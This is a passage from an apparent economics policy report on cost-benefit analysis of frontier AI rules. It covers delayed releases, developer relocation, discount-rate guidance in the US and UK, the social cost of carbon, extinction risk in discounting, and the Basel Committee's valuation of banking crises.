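A rule can also hold back useful models while developers test them or wait for approval. Suppose the illustrative rule's 1 billion dollars covers compliance alone, and that each year's new model is worth an extra 40 billion dollars a year to its users. If the rule delays every release by three months, users lose a quarter of that sum, or 10 billion dollars, each year. The break-even probability becomes:

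p* = (1 billion + 10 billion) / (0.2 × 1 trillion) = 0.055, or 5.5 percent a year

The delay multiplies the break-even probability by 11. It also makes precise estimates of compliance costs much less useful, as the other rows of the table show.

| Assumption | Compliance (billion dollars a year) | Loss from delay (billion dollars a year) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 0 | 0.5% |
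| Three-month delay | 1 | 10 | 5.5% |
| Three-month delay, compliance costs twice as much | 2 | 10 | 6.0% |
| Three-month delay, models worth twice as much | 1 | 20 | 10.5% |
| One-month delay | 1 | 3.3 | 2.2% |
| A full year's benefits counted as lost | 1 | 40 | 20.5% |

The last row shows the effect of a common mistake, which is to count a delayed benefit as a lost one. Users still get the model three months later, so they lose only three months of use. Some of that loss is permanent, for example if a patient dies before a better diagnostic tool arrives. The loss can be much smaller when the benefit comes only once. If a company would save 40 billion dollars once by redesigning its factories, a three-month delay costs it only about 300 million dollars at a 3 percent discount rate.

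The baseline matters as much for delayed benefits as for compliance costs. If developers would spend two months on testing anyway, a rule that requires three months delays release by only one. Customers may also be able to use a rival's model during the delay, and then they lose only the difference in quality.

In *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, Joshua Levine (2025) of the Foundation for American Innovation makes the broader case for counting such losses. He defines a rule's short-run cost as the cost of administering it plus the output that people forgo, and its long-run cost as the products that never appear. He is most concerned about rules that require approval whenever a developer changes a model or uses it for something new. He also cites forecasts that AI will raise world output by 2 to 10 percent within a few years.

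If those forecasts are right, even short delays are expensive. A gain of 7 trillion dollars a year, which is within the forecast range, is about 19 billion dollars a day, so a rule that delayed the whole gain by one day each year would cost more than the three-month delay in the example.

Levine does not estimate how long any particular law would delay a model. None of the three state laws on frontier AI makes developers wait for approval, although the deployment ban that New York dropped could have caused long delays.

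If the optimistic forecasts are right, a disaster would also cost more. Suppose the illustrative catastrophe led governments to stop the use of AI for a year, when AI was adding 7 trillion dollars a year to output. The loss would rise from 1 trillion to 8 trillion dollars, and even with the 10 billion dollar delay the break-even probability would be only about 0.7 percent. An analyst who assumes that AI is worth trillions when estimating the cost of delay should assume the same when estimating the cost of the catastrophe.

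### Whether costly rules cause deaths

Broughel argues that the cost of a rule can cause deaths, because it lowers incomes and people with less money spend less on things that protect them, such as safer homes and healthier habits. He estimates that every 75 million dollars of lost income leads to one death, so a rule costing 1 billion dollars would cause about 13 deaths.

In his example, such a rule saves 50 lives after five years. He assumes that companies would otherwise have invested three quarters of the money at a 7 percent return, and that the income loss needed to cause one death grows by 2 percent a year. He concludes that after about ten years the lost investment has caused enough deaths to cancel the 50 lives saved. But these inputs seem to imply that this takes about 32 years. The lost investment is equivalent to 10 deaths at the start, and the 7 percent return, adjusted for the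 2 percent growth, raises that number by about 4.9 percent a year. Adding about 3 deaths from lost consumption gives a total of 19 after ten years and 50 after about 32.

The argument has a sound basis, since richer people tend to live longer. But sick people also earn less, which makes it hard to tell how many deaths a loss of income causes, and Broughel acknowledges that estimates vary. The number also depends on who loses the money, and a loss to wealthy shareholders of an AI company probably causes fewer deaths than the same loss to low-paid workers.

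Adding these deaths to a standard analysis also risks double counting, because the money people would have spent on their safety is already part of the rule's cost. Even if an analyst added all 13 deaths, at 13 million dollars per statistical life, they would raise the illustrative rule's 1 billion dollar cost by about 170 million dollars and its break-even probability from 0.5 percent to about 0.59 percent.

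A catastrophe also lowers incomes. If its yearly probability is 1 percent, the illustrative rule prevents an expected loss of 2 billion dollars a year. By Broughel's ratio, avoiding that loss prevents about 27 deaths, while the rule's cost causes 13. Applying the ratio to both sides does not change the break-even probability. The deaths caused by the rule's cost count against it only where the prevented harm does not reduce incomes.

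### Fewer developers

Rules can weaken competition if large companies can comply with them more easily than small ones. Levine expects audits and impact assessments to favor companies with big legal teams, and suspects those companies will lobby for such rules. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper that found the EU's data protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and cut the benefit to consumers by about a third.

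Trebbi and Zhang, in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that the share of a company's wage bill spent on compliance tasks was about 47 percent higher at companies with around 500 employees than at the smallest ones, and then fell at larger ones. One possible reason for the lower share at small companies is that many rules exempt them, as the frontier AI laws do.

The state laws set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which cost roughly 100 million dollars in 2023. Training costs alone therefore keep most companies away from the frontier, and an analyst cannot attribute their absence to a rule. As computing power gets cheaper, the threshold will reach smaller developers, but in California and New York the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than 500 million dollars in revenue. A developer approaching that figure would face a sudden rise in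 compliance costs, and may be the most likely to sell itself to a larger rival.

If having fewer developers raises prices, much of what customers lose is a transfer to the remaining companies. The social cost is the use that customers give up, plus any slowdown in innovation. Analysts should also avoid counting compliance costs twice, as developers' spending and as the higher prices that recover it. For frontier AI, weaker competition may have a benefit, since developers in Gan's model race faster and more dangerously when there are more of them.

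### Developers that move abroad

Relocation lowers a rule's benefits and adds to its costs. Suppose that 30 percent of frontier development moves to countries without the rule, that risk is proportional to the amount of development, and that an AI disaster abroad would do as much damage to the home country as one at home. The rule now cuts the probability of catastrophe by 14 percent instead of 20. Compliance costs fall to 700 million dollars a year, but the domestic economy loses, say, 2 billion a year in wages, profits and tax revenue. Even if the benefits are not delayed, the break-even probability rises from 0.5 to about 1.9 percent.

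The outcome is worse if developers are less careful abroad. If the development that moved became 50 percent riskier, the total probability of catastrophe would be about 1 percent higher in relative terms than without the rule, and the rule would have costs but no benefit.

The 2 billion dollars is the loss to the economy, measured as the difference between what engineers and investors earned before the companies left and what they earn afterwards. It is less than the companies' total revenue because the engineers find other jobs and the investors find other uses for their money. An analyst who counts effects on the whole world would also subtract what the host country gains.

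A developer's incentive to move depends on what triggers the rule. If a rule covers every model sold in a country, a developer cannot escape it by moving its laboratory, though it can stop selling there. If the rule covers only models trained in the country, the developer can avoid it by training elsewhere. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, has a similar gap, because companies in the EU need authorisation to use the most hazardous chemicals, but finished goods made with those chemicals elsewhere can enter without it. The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) acknowledged that this could make European companies less competitive.

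It is less clear whether companies left because of REACH. Employment in the EU's chemical industry fell from 1.37 million in 2003 to 1.16 million in 2013, but it fell more before 2008 than afterwards, and the studies that the Commission reviewed found no link to REACH. Companies had complained that uncertainty about future restrictions affected where they built plants, but the evidence was "limited to anecdotal facts", according to the Commission's evaluation. Some plants may still have moved, because companies rarely announce decisions not to build.

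The evidence for AI companies is even thinner. Levine asserts that the EU's AI Act is already discouraging leading developers from launching products in Europe, but he gives no count of withheld launches. He wrote in June 2025, two months before the act's duties for general-purpose models began, so any effect by then came from companies anticipating the rules. He also points out that the seven largest American technology companies were worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU. That gap is much older than the AI Act and has many causes, including the size of capital markets, so most of it belongs in the baseline.

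Critics of American rules also fear that China would take the lead, but O'Keefe and Frazier note that China regulates its own AI industry too. Launch records could provide better evidence. An analyst could measure the delay between each model's American and European releases, before and after August 2025, and compare the change with that in other countries outside the United States. Without such data, an agency can report the break-even probability for several rates of relocation, including zero.

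## Discount rates and the value of the future

Developers start paying for tests and audits as soon as a rule takes effect, but some of the harm it prevents might otherwise have happened decades later. The discount rate barely matters for a catastrophe that could happen in the next few years, but it can decide the result of the analysis for distant or permanent losses. Governments disagree about the right rate, and the United States and the United Kingdom have both changed theirs since 2023.

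### How economists derive a rate

Economists derive discount rates in two main ways. One is to look at what money earns in markets. If a rule takes $100 from a business that would have invested it at 7 percent, society gives up $107 next year, so the rule's benefits should be worth at least $107 by then. If it takes the money from a household that would have saved it in government bonds at 3 percent, the figure is $103. Business investment earns more mainly because investors want compensation for risk and governments tax profits.

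The other way starts from people's wellbeing and leads to the Ramsey rule, named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the idea in 1928. Suppose a government takes one dollar of consumption from people today and gives them 1 + r dollars next year. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar adds less wellbeing as people get richer, in proportion to c^(−η), where c is their consumption. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If consumption grows at a rate g, a dollar next year therefore adds (1 + g)^(−η) times as much wellbeing as a dollar today. The government may also be impatient and count next year's wellbeing for less, dividing it by 1 + δ. The exchange leaves people exactly as well off when:

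1 + r = (1 + δ) × (1 + g)^η, or approximately r = δ + η × g

With impatience (δ) of 0.5 percent, an η of 1 and growth of 2 percent, the discount rate is 2.5 percent. If people expected to become 2 percent poorer each year, the rate would be −1.5 percent, and the government should value a future dollar more than a present one.

Market returns are easy to observe, but they reflect only the saving choices of people alive today. They can also move for unrelated reasons, as when central banks bought large amounts of government debt and pushed yields down. The Ramsey rule makes the reasons for a rate explicit, but δ is partly an ethical judgement and economists disagree about η.

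### The official rates

Under the 2003 text of Circular A-4, US agencies calculate a rule's net present value at both 3 and 7 percent. The lower rate is roughly what ten-year US government bonds had paid above inflation over the previous three decades, and it suits rules that mainly reduce what people consume. The higher rate is an estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital, and it suits rules that mainly displace investment. If a rule has important effects on later generations, agencies may add a calculation at a rate below 3 percent.

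The 2023 revision replaced both rates with a default of 2 percent because market interest rates had fallen. Febrizio and colleagues note that the draft had proposed 1.7 percent. For effects far in the future, the rate stayed at 2.0 percent until 2079 and then declined gradually to 1.1 percent, according to Bergeson & Campbell.

Discount rates decline with the time horizon because nobody knows what the right rate will be. If it is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent, 100 dollars a century from now is worth either 37 dollars today or less than 1 dollar. The average is about 19 dollars, which corresponds to a constant rate of 1.7 percent, below the 3 percent average of the two rates. Over 30 years, the same calculation gives 2.4 percent. The average value depends more on the lower rate as the benefit moves further into the future.

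The revision accounted for displaced investment with the shadow price of capital, the amount of consumption people eventually lose for each dollar of investment displaced. Suppose a fifth of the illustrative rule's 1 billion dollar cost comes out of investment, and each of those dollars would have produced consumption with a present value of 1.50 dollars. The cost then counts as 1.1 billion dollars, and the analyst discounts everything at 2 percent. Under the older method, the analyst discounts benefits at 7 percent for every year of delay, however small the share of the cost that came from investment.

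The 2003 text and its 3 and 7 percent rates returned in 2025 under President Trump's Executive Order 14192, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains. OMB also publishes discount rates each year based on the interest rates assumed in the federal budget, but OMB (2026) told agencies that these do not apply to regulatory analysis.

The UK used market returns until 2003 and the Ramsey rule afterwards. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a supplement to the Green Book, the government's manual for appraising policies, set out the version that applied until this autumn:

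3.5 percent = 0.5 percent for impatience + 1.0 percent for catastrophic risk + 1.0 × 2.0 percent for growth

The rate fell to 3 percent after 30 years and 2.5 percent after 75. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (June 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom recommended starting at 3 percent. They lowered the growth forecast to 1.5 percent and raised η to 1.25. They also subtracted half a point because people save more when they fear a deep slump, which lowers interest rates. The result was 1.875 percent. British government bonds were paying about 2 percent above inflation, so Freeman and Groom settled on 2 percent.

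They then added one point for risk, because a typical public project, such as a railway, brings the largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need the money least. For "social insurance" projects, which protect society against severe shocks such as pandemics, they recommended a rate of 1.5 percent, to be used only with the Treasury's explicit consent.

In September the Treasury announced the cut in the discount rate to 3 percent, and on 28 October it updated *The Green Book* (2026), which also covers the appraisal of regulations. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026).

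| Guidance | Discount rate | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Circular A-4 (2003) | 3 and 7 percent | Restored in 2025 |
| Circular A-4 (2023) | 2 percent, declining to 1.1 percent | Revoked |
| Green Book, 2003 to October 2026 | 3.5 percent, declining to 2.5 percent | Replaced |
| Green Book, since 28 October 2026 | 3 percent headline rate | In force |

### Near, distant and permanent losses

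Now suppose that the illustrative rule's benefits come later than its costs, so that 1 billion dollars spent this year cuts by a fifth the probability of a 1 trillion dollar loss that would happen T years later. Each year of delay raises the break-even probability by the discount rate:

p* = 0.5 percent × (1 + r)^T

| Discount rate | Loss 3 years later | Loss 30 years later | Loss 100 years later |
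|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.52% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 0.53% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| 3% | 0.55% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| 7% | 0.61% | 3.8% | Above 100% |

For a loss three years away, raising the discount rate from 2 to 7 percent increases the break-even probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Delayed product releases and voluntary safety work both had much larger effects in earlier examples. Most people who call for frontier AI rules fear a catastrophe within years, so the discount rate should not be their main dispute with regulators. For a loss 30 years away, the same increase in the rate quadruples the break-even probability. At 7 percent, no probability would justify the spending for a loss a century away.

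A catastrophe that happens soon can also do permanent damage. Suppose it destroys 50 billion dollars of output every year from next year on, instead of 1 trillion once. The present value of that loss is 2.5 trillion dollars at a 2 percent discount rate and 714 billion at 7 percent, so the break-even probability rises from 0.2 percent to 0.7 percent.

The gap widens if the damage grows with the economy. With growth of 1.5 percent a year, the break-even probability is 0.05 percent at a 2 percent discount rate and 0.55 percent at a 7 percent rate, eleven times as high. An agency that expects an AI disaster to cause lasting damage, such as from a pathogen that keeps circulating, therefore needs to justify its discount rate carefully.

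The choice of discount rate can also decide whether the benefits of a long-lived public project exceed its costs. In an example from CETEx's *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting*, a policy's benefits equal 44 percent of its costs at a discount rate of 3.5 percent and 117 percent at 1.4 percent.

### The social cost of carbon

The longest political fight over discounting concerns the social cost of carbon. Much of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide occurs decades after it is emitted, and most occurs outside the country that emitted it. US agencies have used estimates of this cost since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The *New York Times* (2025) reported that the estimate was 42 dollars a ton under President Obama, less than 5 in President Trump's first term and 190 under President Biden.

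Trump's officials counted only harm within the United States and added calculations at a 7 percent discount rate. The Government Accountability Office compared the estimates in 2020, using 2018 dollars. At 3 percent, the estimate was about 50 dollars for worldwide harm and about 7 dollars for domestic harm. At 7 percent, the domestic estimate fell to about 1 dollar.

Each change therefore cut the estimate about sevenfold. The dollar split between them depends on which is applied first. Counting only domestic harm comes first here, so it accounts for 43 of the 49 dollars lost. If the higher rate shrinks the worldwide figure in the same proportion, applying the rate first would attribute the 43 dollars to it instead.

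The rise under Biden had different causes. His administration went back to counting worldwide harm and at first used 51 dollars, at a 3 percent rate. In 2023, EPA published a figure of 190 dollars, using a 2 percent rate and newer models of climate change and the damage it causes. With the same models, the figure was 120 dollars at 2.5 percent and 340 at 1.5 percent. *Circular A-4: Practical Advances in Discounting for Policy Decisions* (2025), a journal article on the revised guidance, estimates that moving from 3 to 2 percent can by itself more than double the social cost of carbon. The rate therefore explains at least half of the increase in proportional terms, and the new models explain most of the rest.

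Supporters of domestic figures argue that American agencies should weigh the interests of the Americans who bear a rule's cost. Supporters of worldwide figures answer that Americans benefit when other countries cut emissions, and that other governments are less likely to cut theirs if the United States ignores harm abroad.

Both arguments apply to AI. If the illustrative 1 trillion dollar loss is a worldwide total and a quarter of it falls on Americans, counting only American losses raises the break-even probability from 0.5 to 2 percent. If the loss is also 30 years away and the agency discounts it at 7 percent, the break-even probability rises to about 15 percent. If the agency instead counts losses worldwide and discounts them at 2 percent, the break-even probability for the same catastrophe is 0.9 percent.

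US agencies now mostly leave climate damage out of their cost-benefit totals. In May 2025, OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* ended the uniform federal estimate of the social cost of carbon. Agencies may put a dollar value on emissions only where a statute plainly requires it (Chemnick 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). Even then, they should do only the minimum analysis required and count only domestic effects unless the law demands more, according to Argus Media. OMB said the uncertainties were too great. The economist Michael Greenstone, who helped develop the measure, told Friedman of the *New York Times* that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

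OMB is right that the estimates are very uncertain, since changing the discount rate by one percentage point can double them. But an effect without a dollar value counts as zero in the total, and zero is less plausible than most of the estimates. EPA applied similar reasoning to OMB's in January 2026, when it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone on the grounds that earlier figures had given "false precision" (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). Estimates of harm from frontier AI are more uncertain than either set of estimates, so an agency that followed this practice would report an AI rule's costs and no benefits, unless it added a break-even calculation.

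### Faster growth and survivable disasters

Some forecasters expect AI to raise economic growth far above its past rate. Under the Ramsey rule, faster growth raises the discount rate, because an extra dollar adds less to the wellbeing of richer people. With Freeman and Groom's values for impatience and η, the discount rate before any adjustment for risk is about 2.4 percent if the economy grows 1.5 percent a year, and 13 percent if it grows 10 percent a year.

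Later catastrophes may still matter at a 13 percent discount rate, because a richer society has more to lose. The table shows the break-even probability for a loss 30 years after the spending. In one column the loss stays at 1 trillion dollars, and in the other it grows with the economy.

| Yearly growth | Ramsey rate | Loss stays at 1 trillion dollars | Loss grows with the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
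| 1.5% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 13% | 20% | 1.1% |

The last column is usually more realistic, because a richer society owns more property and people pay more to reduce their risk of death. Subtracting g from both sides of the Ramsey rule shows why growth then matters so much less:

r − g = δ + (η − 1) × g

If η is 1, growth cancels out, but with an η of 2, the 1.1 percent in the table would be 7.7 percent. People who think a dollar matters far less to the rich than to the poor therefore have a reason to spend less now on protecting a much richer future.

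The simple rule also assumes that growth is certain. Suppose consumption has a 90 percent chance of growing 10 percent a year for 30 years, and a 10 percent chance of falling to half of today's level after an AI disaster. With an η of 1.25, an extra dollar after the disaster adds about 85 times as much wellbeing as an extra dollar after 30 years of growth, so the discount rate for a benefit that arrives in either case falls from 13 to about 5 percent. If growth in the good case is an ordinary 1.5 percent a year, the same chance of disaster lowers the rate from 2.4 to about 1.5 percent.

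Freeman and Groom base their social insurance rate on this reasoning. In *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the British professional body, calls the idea closely aligned with actuarial thinking. Whether that rate suits a frontier AI rule depends on the disaster the rule is meant to prevent. The rate clearly suits a rule against a disaster that would halve consumption. But a loss of 1 trillion dollars is only about 3 percent of a year's US output, and AI accidents may be most common in boom years, when companies use AI most. Protection against such accidents helps when people are relatively rich, so the standard rate suits it better.

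Bond markets give little sign of a boom. In June 2026 British government bonds paid between 1.7 and 2.2 percent above inflation over 10 to 40 years, and investors sure of 10 percent growth would have demanded far more. Bond buyers may not have expected such growth, or may have given some weight to disasters. Freeman and Groom advise reviewing the discount rate every five years, and sooner if growth forecasts change substantially.

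A strict enough AI rule could slow economic growth, which would change the discount rate used to evaluate the rule. For projects that may change the growth of the whole economy, Freeman and Groom recommend replacing the standard rate with explicit welfare analysis. The analyst forecasts consumption in every year with and without the rule, converts both forecasts into wellbeing, and compares the totals. This method doesn't need a single discount rate, but it still needs values for δ and η.

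### Extinction inside the discount rate

The risk of a survivable disaster lowers the discount rate, but the risk of human extinction raises it, because a future benefit is worthless if nobody is left to receive it. If the yearly probability of extinction is h, the probability that people will be alive to receive a benefit t years from now is (1 − h)^t. Multiplying the benefit by that probability has almost the same effect as adding h to the discount rate. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government study of climate economics, justified its impatience rate of 0.1 percent a year this way.

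The Green Book's 1 percent allowance for catastrophic risk was less clearly defined. HM Treasury described it as covering unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as natural disasters, along with a small premium for the tendency of benefits to rise and fall with incomes. Freeman and Groom found that it mixed existential risk, individual deaths and the risk that projects become obsolete, in unspecified amounts. If it had all been extinction risk, it would have implied a 26 percent chance of extinction within 30 years. They recommended keeping the 1 percent but treating it purely as a premium for economic risk.

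An extinction allowance in the discount rate does no harm when appraising a bridge, because the bridge does not change the chance of extinction, but a frontier AI rule might change it. Suppose that the discount rate is 2 percent before any allowance, that the yearly probability of extinction is 1 percent, and that the rule permanently cuts this probability to 0.8 percent. The full discount rate then falls from 3 percent to 2.8 percent, which raises the value of a flood barrier that brings benefits of 10 billion dollars a year forever from 333 billion to 357 billion dollars. The value of every other permanent asset rises by the same 7 percent. An analyst who discounts at 3 percent both with and without the rule will miss this benefit.

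A fixed allowance can also make new evidence of danger count against policies meant to reduce it. If officials became more worried about AI and raised the allowance from 1 to 5 percent, the weight on benefits 30 years away would fall from 74 to 21 percent of its value without the allowance, and every policy with distant benefits would look worse.

The solution is to take extinction out of the rate and put the probability of survival into the benefits. Writing S_t for the probability that society survives to year t, the analyst calculates:

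NPV = Σ S_t × (B_t − C_t) / (1 + r)^t

The analyst does this twice, using the survival probabilities without the rule and then those with it. The formula also handles temporary effects, which a constant rate cannot. If the rule cuts the yearly risk from 1 to 0.8 percent for only ten years, survival to any later year becomes about 2 percent more likely in relative terms. With this formula, the analyst must use a discount rate without an extinction allowance to avoid counting the risk twice.

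These calculations cover only how survival affects benefits that a government has already counted. The next section covers the separate problem of valuing humanity's survival itself. For irreversible outcomes such as extinction, Freeman and Groom would use methods that value keeping options open rather than a discount rate.

### Whether to discount future lives

Because agencies give deaths a monetary value, discounting reduces the weight of future deaths as well as future costs. At 7 percent, preventing one death today counts as much as preventing 7.6 deaths 30 years from now. The figure is 2.4 at 3 percent and 1.6 at 1.5 percent, the Green Book's rate for health and life until October.

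Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments merely because they are later. A child who dies in a pandemic in 2056 loses as much as one who dies in 2026, and people not yet born cannot object to the discount rate. The Stern Review reached a similar conclusion about policies that irreversibly transfer wealth from the future to the present. Since then, the Treasury has asked for a second calculation that leaves out impatience when an appraisal extends more than 50 years ahead. Under the rates in its February 2026 guidance, leaving out impatience raises the weight on effects a century away by about half.

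The growth part of the Ramsey rule is also hard to apply to lives, because an extra dollar matters less to richer people but an extra year of life does not. HM Treasury therefore left growth out of its discount rate for health, which gives 1.5 percent.

Economists who favor discounting lives argue mainly that a government would otherwise keep putting off saving them. A government could spend 13 million dollars to save one statistical life today, or invest the money at 3 percent for 30 years and then save 2.4 lives at the same price per life. If it discounted money but not lives, it would prefer to wait, and in 30 years it would prefer to wait again. But the argument assumes that the price of saving a life stays the same and that the opportunity lasts, and a government that saves its AI testing budget until 2056 cannot use it to stop a pandemic in 2030.

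Other economists defend impatience because people show it in their own choices. That evidence is weaker for health than for money. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, the health economist Hayden Holmes points out that nobody can save health, and that many people would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier later. A person's impatience about their own old age also gives little guidance on how to weigh the lives of strangers.

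Freeman and Groom propose a compromise that keeps one discount rate for everything. Analysts would convert health effects into money in the year they occur, using a value that rises as people get richer, and then discount the money as usual. If the value of a statistical life starts at 13 million dollars and rises 2 percent a year, it reaches 23.5 million dollars in 30 years, which is worth 9.7 million dollars today at a 3 percent discount rate. A life saved in 30 years then counts for about three quarters as much as one saved now.

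The compromise changes the result for the illustrative rule if the 1 trillion dollar loss consists of deaths, about 77,000 of them at 13 million dollars each. For deaths 30 years away, it lowers the break-even probability at a 3 percent discount rate from 1.2 to 0.7 percent. Much of the dispute over discounting lives therefore disappears once agencies let the value of a life grow with income.

The treatment of impatience remains in dispute, and Freeman and Groom would settle it outside the discount rate. They recommend a single official rate with no alternative calculations, which prevents departments from choosing the rate that suits a project. For policies that affect later generations, they would also publish the undiscounted benefits and costs for each period, so that ministers can debate fairness separately. For a frontier AI rule, a table could show the expected deaths prevented in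 each decade next to the discounted total.

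## Putting a value on an unlikely catastrophe

Discounting determines how much a future loss counts today, but analysts still have to estimate the size and probability of the loss. The standard method, already used for the illustrative rule, multiplies the yearly probability of the catastrophe without the rule (p) by the fraction by which the rule cuts that probability (f) and by the loss (L). It treats a 1 percent chance of losing 1 trillion dollars as equal to a certain loss of 10 billion. Bank regulators have applied it most fully, to banking crises, which have happened often enough to count.

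### How the Basel Committee priced banking crises

A bank's capital is the money its owners have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators that sets international standards, proposed that banks hold more capital. The committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010) compares the world before the reforms with the world after banks have fully adjusted to them.

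The analysts first estimated how often banking crises occur. Two lists for the committee's member countries contained 24 and 34 crises over 25 years, which gave a yearly probability of 3.6 to 5.2 percent per country, or about 4.5 percent on average.

The committee then estimated the cost of a crisis from earlier studies. The median loss was 19 percent of one year's output in studies that assumed output would eventually return to its old path, 158 percent in studies that allowed for permanent damage, and 63 percent across all comparable studies. At the committee's 5 percent discount rate, a permanent 3 percent drop in output amounts to a loss of 63 percent of one year's output, and a permanent 7.5 percent drop amounts to 158 percent. At a 2.5 percent discount rate, both losses would nearly double.

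The committee then averaged six models to estimate how banks' capital affects the probability of a crisis. When capital equals 7 percent of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily, the yearly probability is 4.6 percent. It falls to 3.0 percent at 8 percent capital, 1.4 percent at 10 and 0.3 percent at 15.

To estimate the costs, the analysts assumed banks would pass the whole expense on to borrowers. Each extra point of capital would then raise loan rates by 0.13 percentage points and lower output by 0.09 percent, the median of 13 economic models. They considered this close to an upper bound, because safer banks should raise money more cheaply.

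The first extra point of capital therefore has a yearly benefit of 0.96 percent of output at the median loss, and costs 0.09 percent. The table shows the net benefit of raising capital from 7 percent to higher levels, as a percentage of yearly output.

| Capital ratio | No permanent damage | Moderate permanent damage | Large permanent damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.87 | 2.32 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 1.71 | 4.70 |
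| 13% | 0.21 | 1.96 | 5.73 |
| 15% | 0.08 | 1.92 | 5.90 |

The benefits of the first percentage point of added capital easily exceed its costs in every column. They would still cover the costs if the yearly probability of a crisis were only 0.4 percent at the median loss, or 1.4 percent if crises did no permanent damage. Whether crises do lasting harm matters much more for how far regulators should go. The net benefit peaks at 10 percent capital if they do none, at 13 percent if they do a moderate amount, and at 15 percent or higher if they do a lot.

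The committee acknowledged possible errors in both directions. Studies may overstate the cost of crises by measuring it from the peak of an unsustainable boom, and banks might respond to the rules by taking hidden risks. But governments spent heavily to soften past crises, which made the recorded losses smaller.

The committee also left out the premium that people who dislike risk would pay to avoid a disaster. If the value of an extra dollar falls by about 1.5 percent for each 1 percent rise in consumption (η = 1.5), a one-year fall in consumption of 3 percent counts for about 2 percent more than its money value, and a fall by half counts for about 66 percent more. Leaving out the premium is therefore a small error for a 1 trillion dollar loss spread across the United States, but a large one for a collapse in consumption.

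The Institute of International Finance, a banking trade body, produced a rival estimate that the new capital rules would cut output in the United States, Japan and the EU by 3.1 percent. A commentary from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that the trade body had not quantified the benefits, citing only unspecified "stability gains". The British assessment of AI rules did not quantify the benefits either.

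When the Bank of England (2015) adapted the Basel method to British banks, it updated the baseline to include other regulations governments had adopted since the crisis. If those regulations already make crises rarer or milder, another percentage point of capital is worth less.

Diminishing returns help explain a more recent American dispute. In July 2023 US regulators proposed raising large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent. The largest banks would have needed roughly $2 more capital for every $100 of risk-weighted assets. Banks and some Federal Reserve governors objected that the regulators had not shown that the benefits would exceed the costs. In September 2024 the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, said he would support a 9 percent increase instead, and the regulators never adopted the 2023 version.

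Suppose the banks raised their capital from 12 percent to 14. By the Basel Committee's figures, with its rules on liquid assets also in force, this would reduce output by 0.13 percent a year if crises do no permanent damage, make no difference if they do moderate permanent damage, and increase output by 0.25 percent a year if they do large permanent damage. The committee used older definitions of capital, so this is only a rough guide. But both sides could have cited the same official study, and their disagreement would have been about how much lasting damage a crisis does.

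### A standard price for a crisis

Agencies that regulate health and safety use a standard value for a statistical life, so that one agency does not spend a hundred times as much as another to prevent the same harm. In *Benefit-Cost Analysis for Financial Regulation* (2013), the lawyer Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed an equivalent for finance, a "statistical cost of a crisis" that regulators could use to convert a small cut in the probability of a crisis into dollars. They thought experts could agree on a range of 150 billion to 3 trillion dollars, or 1 to 20 percent of American output at the time, and favored 1 to 2 trillion. They argued that using even an inaccurate figure would waste less than using none.

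Posner and Weyl's range may be too low. The Basel Committee's median loss of 63 percent of output would have been about 9.5 trillion dollars for the United States, three times their upper limit. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what they counted, since the committee added up the output lost over many years. To end their disputes, agencies would therefore need to agree on what the price covers as well as on the price itself.

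The illustrative rule has a break-even probability of 3.3 percent a year if the loss is 150 billion dollars, and 0.17 percent a year if it is 3 trillion dollars. A standard dollar value for an AI catastrophe would stop agencies from choosing whichever figure suits them. But it would also hide differences between catastrophes, because no single value fits both a power grid failure and an engineered pandemic.

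The law professor John Coates rejects the whole approach. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015), he examined six rules, including the Basel capital requirements, and concluded that nobody can yet produce precise and reliable figures for them. One of the six requires companies to report on their controls against accounting fraud. To value that rule, analysts need to know how much fraud exists, and companies hide it. Coates found a promising study, which implied that hidden fraud costs investors at least 500 billion dollars, but it was unpublished and there were few others like it. He also argues that financial behaviour changes too quickly for past patterns to hold. That objection applies even more strongly to AI.

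The economist John Cochrane (2014) doubts that adding cost-benefit analysis to the usual American regulatory process would improve financial rules much. He would rather redesign the process so that regulators, industry and consumers are likely to reach a good policy together.

Posner and Weyl answered Coates in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulations* (2015). A regulator who picks a capital ratio of 5 percent has already implicitly estimated what crises cost and how much capital prevents them. Publishing the estimate lets others criticize it, which leads to better research. For industries that change quickly, they suggested that companies seek approval before selling a new product, as drug makers do, to give regulators time to study it.

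The point about implicit estimates is strong, and it also applies to inaction. A government that declines to adopt the illustrative rule acts as if p × f × L were below 1 billion dollars a year. But publishing an estimate improves it only if evidence can later correct it. Researchers could test the Basel figures against dozens of crises, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Approval before sale would also bring back the cost of delay, which was ten times the cost of compliance in the earlier example.

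### When the loss is everyone

Some supporters of AI rules fear a disaster that kills everyone. At $13 million per statistical life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be valued at about $4.4 quadrillion. The table applies the break-even formula for the illustrative rule to losses of different sizes.
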